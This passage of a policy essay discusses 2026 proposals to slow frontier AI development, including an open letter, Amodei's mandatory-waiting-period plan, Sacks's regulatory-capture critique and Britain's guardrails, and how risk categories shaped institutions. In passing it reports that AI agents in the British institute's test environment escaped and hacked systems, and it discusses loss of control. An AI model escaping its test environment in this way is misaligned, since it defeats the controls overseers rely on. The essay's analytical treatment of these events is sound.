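As with the Hugging Face attack, seeing safeguards only as protection against malicious users may have contributed to these incidents, though the configuration error could have happened regardless of how the risks were categorized. The British institute has since tightened its test environment and described the work that remains.

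### Proposals to slow the race

On the day the British institute noticed the escaping data, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about AI that builds better AI, but the letter treats competition as the obstacle to slowing down. That may be why they appealed to the government rather than to their own managers.

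In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. These measures mainly address misuse or misalignment of a single company's model. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, to give researchers time to look for misalignment. If a law required this wait, no company it covered could gain an advantage by skipping it.

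An American law would not bind foreign developers. In July 2026 the British institute estimated that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One 75-day wait would be shorter than the smaller gap, but two would reduce it by five months if Chinese developers kept the same pace. This supports the letter's call for an international effort. But the estimate covers only hacking, and developers who learn from American models might slow down too.

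David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. On this view, the danger is that a few companies will use fear of AI to entrench their position. The charge is about concentrated power, but it is also structural, because rules can favor large companies even when nobody intends it.

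Some parts of the plan are more open to this charge than others. If assessments and inspections cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $100 million. Exempting small developers would solve much of that problem. The waiting period would mainly affect companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so it is a less obvious way to hold back smaller rivals. But even a self-interested proposal could reduce the risk, and the race could be harmful even if Sacks is right.

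In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls for four international guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must benefit the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The first guardrail addresses misalignment and loss of control, and the last partly addresses misuse. None mentions competition between developers, although an agreement among governments could restrain that competition.

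### Politics, events and categories

Politics and events may have set these agendas, and the categories may mostly have described decisions that officials had already made. The renamings fit this explanation. The British growth plan, published a month before the institute changed its name, never mentioned "harm", "safety" or "threat", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Lutnick's complaint about censorship was also a political argument and included no new finding about which dangers were most likely.

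Events also seem to have influenced funding. In October 2026, after the summer's incidents had increased pressure on governments, Britain announced another £120 million for the institute (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The same package included £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory, which the escaped agents' hacking can't explain. Biological weapons had been among the institute's subjects since 2023, which suggests that an established category can attract money even when the latest alarm concerns something else. But *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions recent news of terrorists' attempts to use language models as weapons, which may also have contributed.

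By late November the prime minister was calling it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July. The institute had just warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The week before, an AI-assisted attack had probably forced a government department's services offline. With so much happening at once, nobody can isolate the effect of any one risk category.

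Loss of control was on the British institute's list in 2023, almost three years before its own agents escaped, and stayed there through changes in the governing party and the institute's name. The institute already had alignment researchers at the time of the incident, and they published their investigation within three months. Events can explain why ministers paid attention to that work in 2026, but they can't explain why the institute already had a team to do it.

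Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structural risk in 2019, and proposals for rules that bind all competitors date back at least as far. Yet the head of a leading laboratory proposed a legally required waiting period only after seven more years of progress in AI and a summer of incidents. One reason may be that an institute can test models for misalignment but not for a race between competitors. The British institute also can't impose a slower pace. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power even to make a company share a model.
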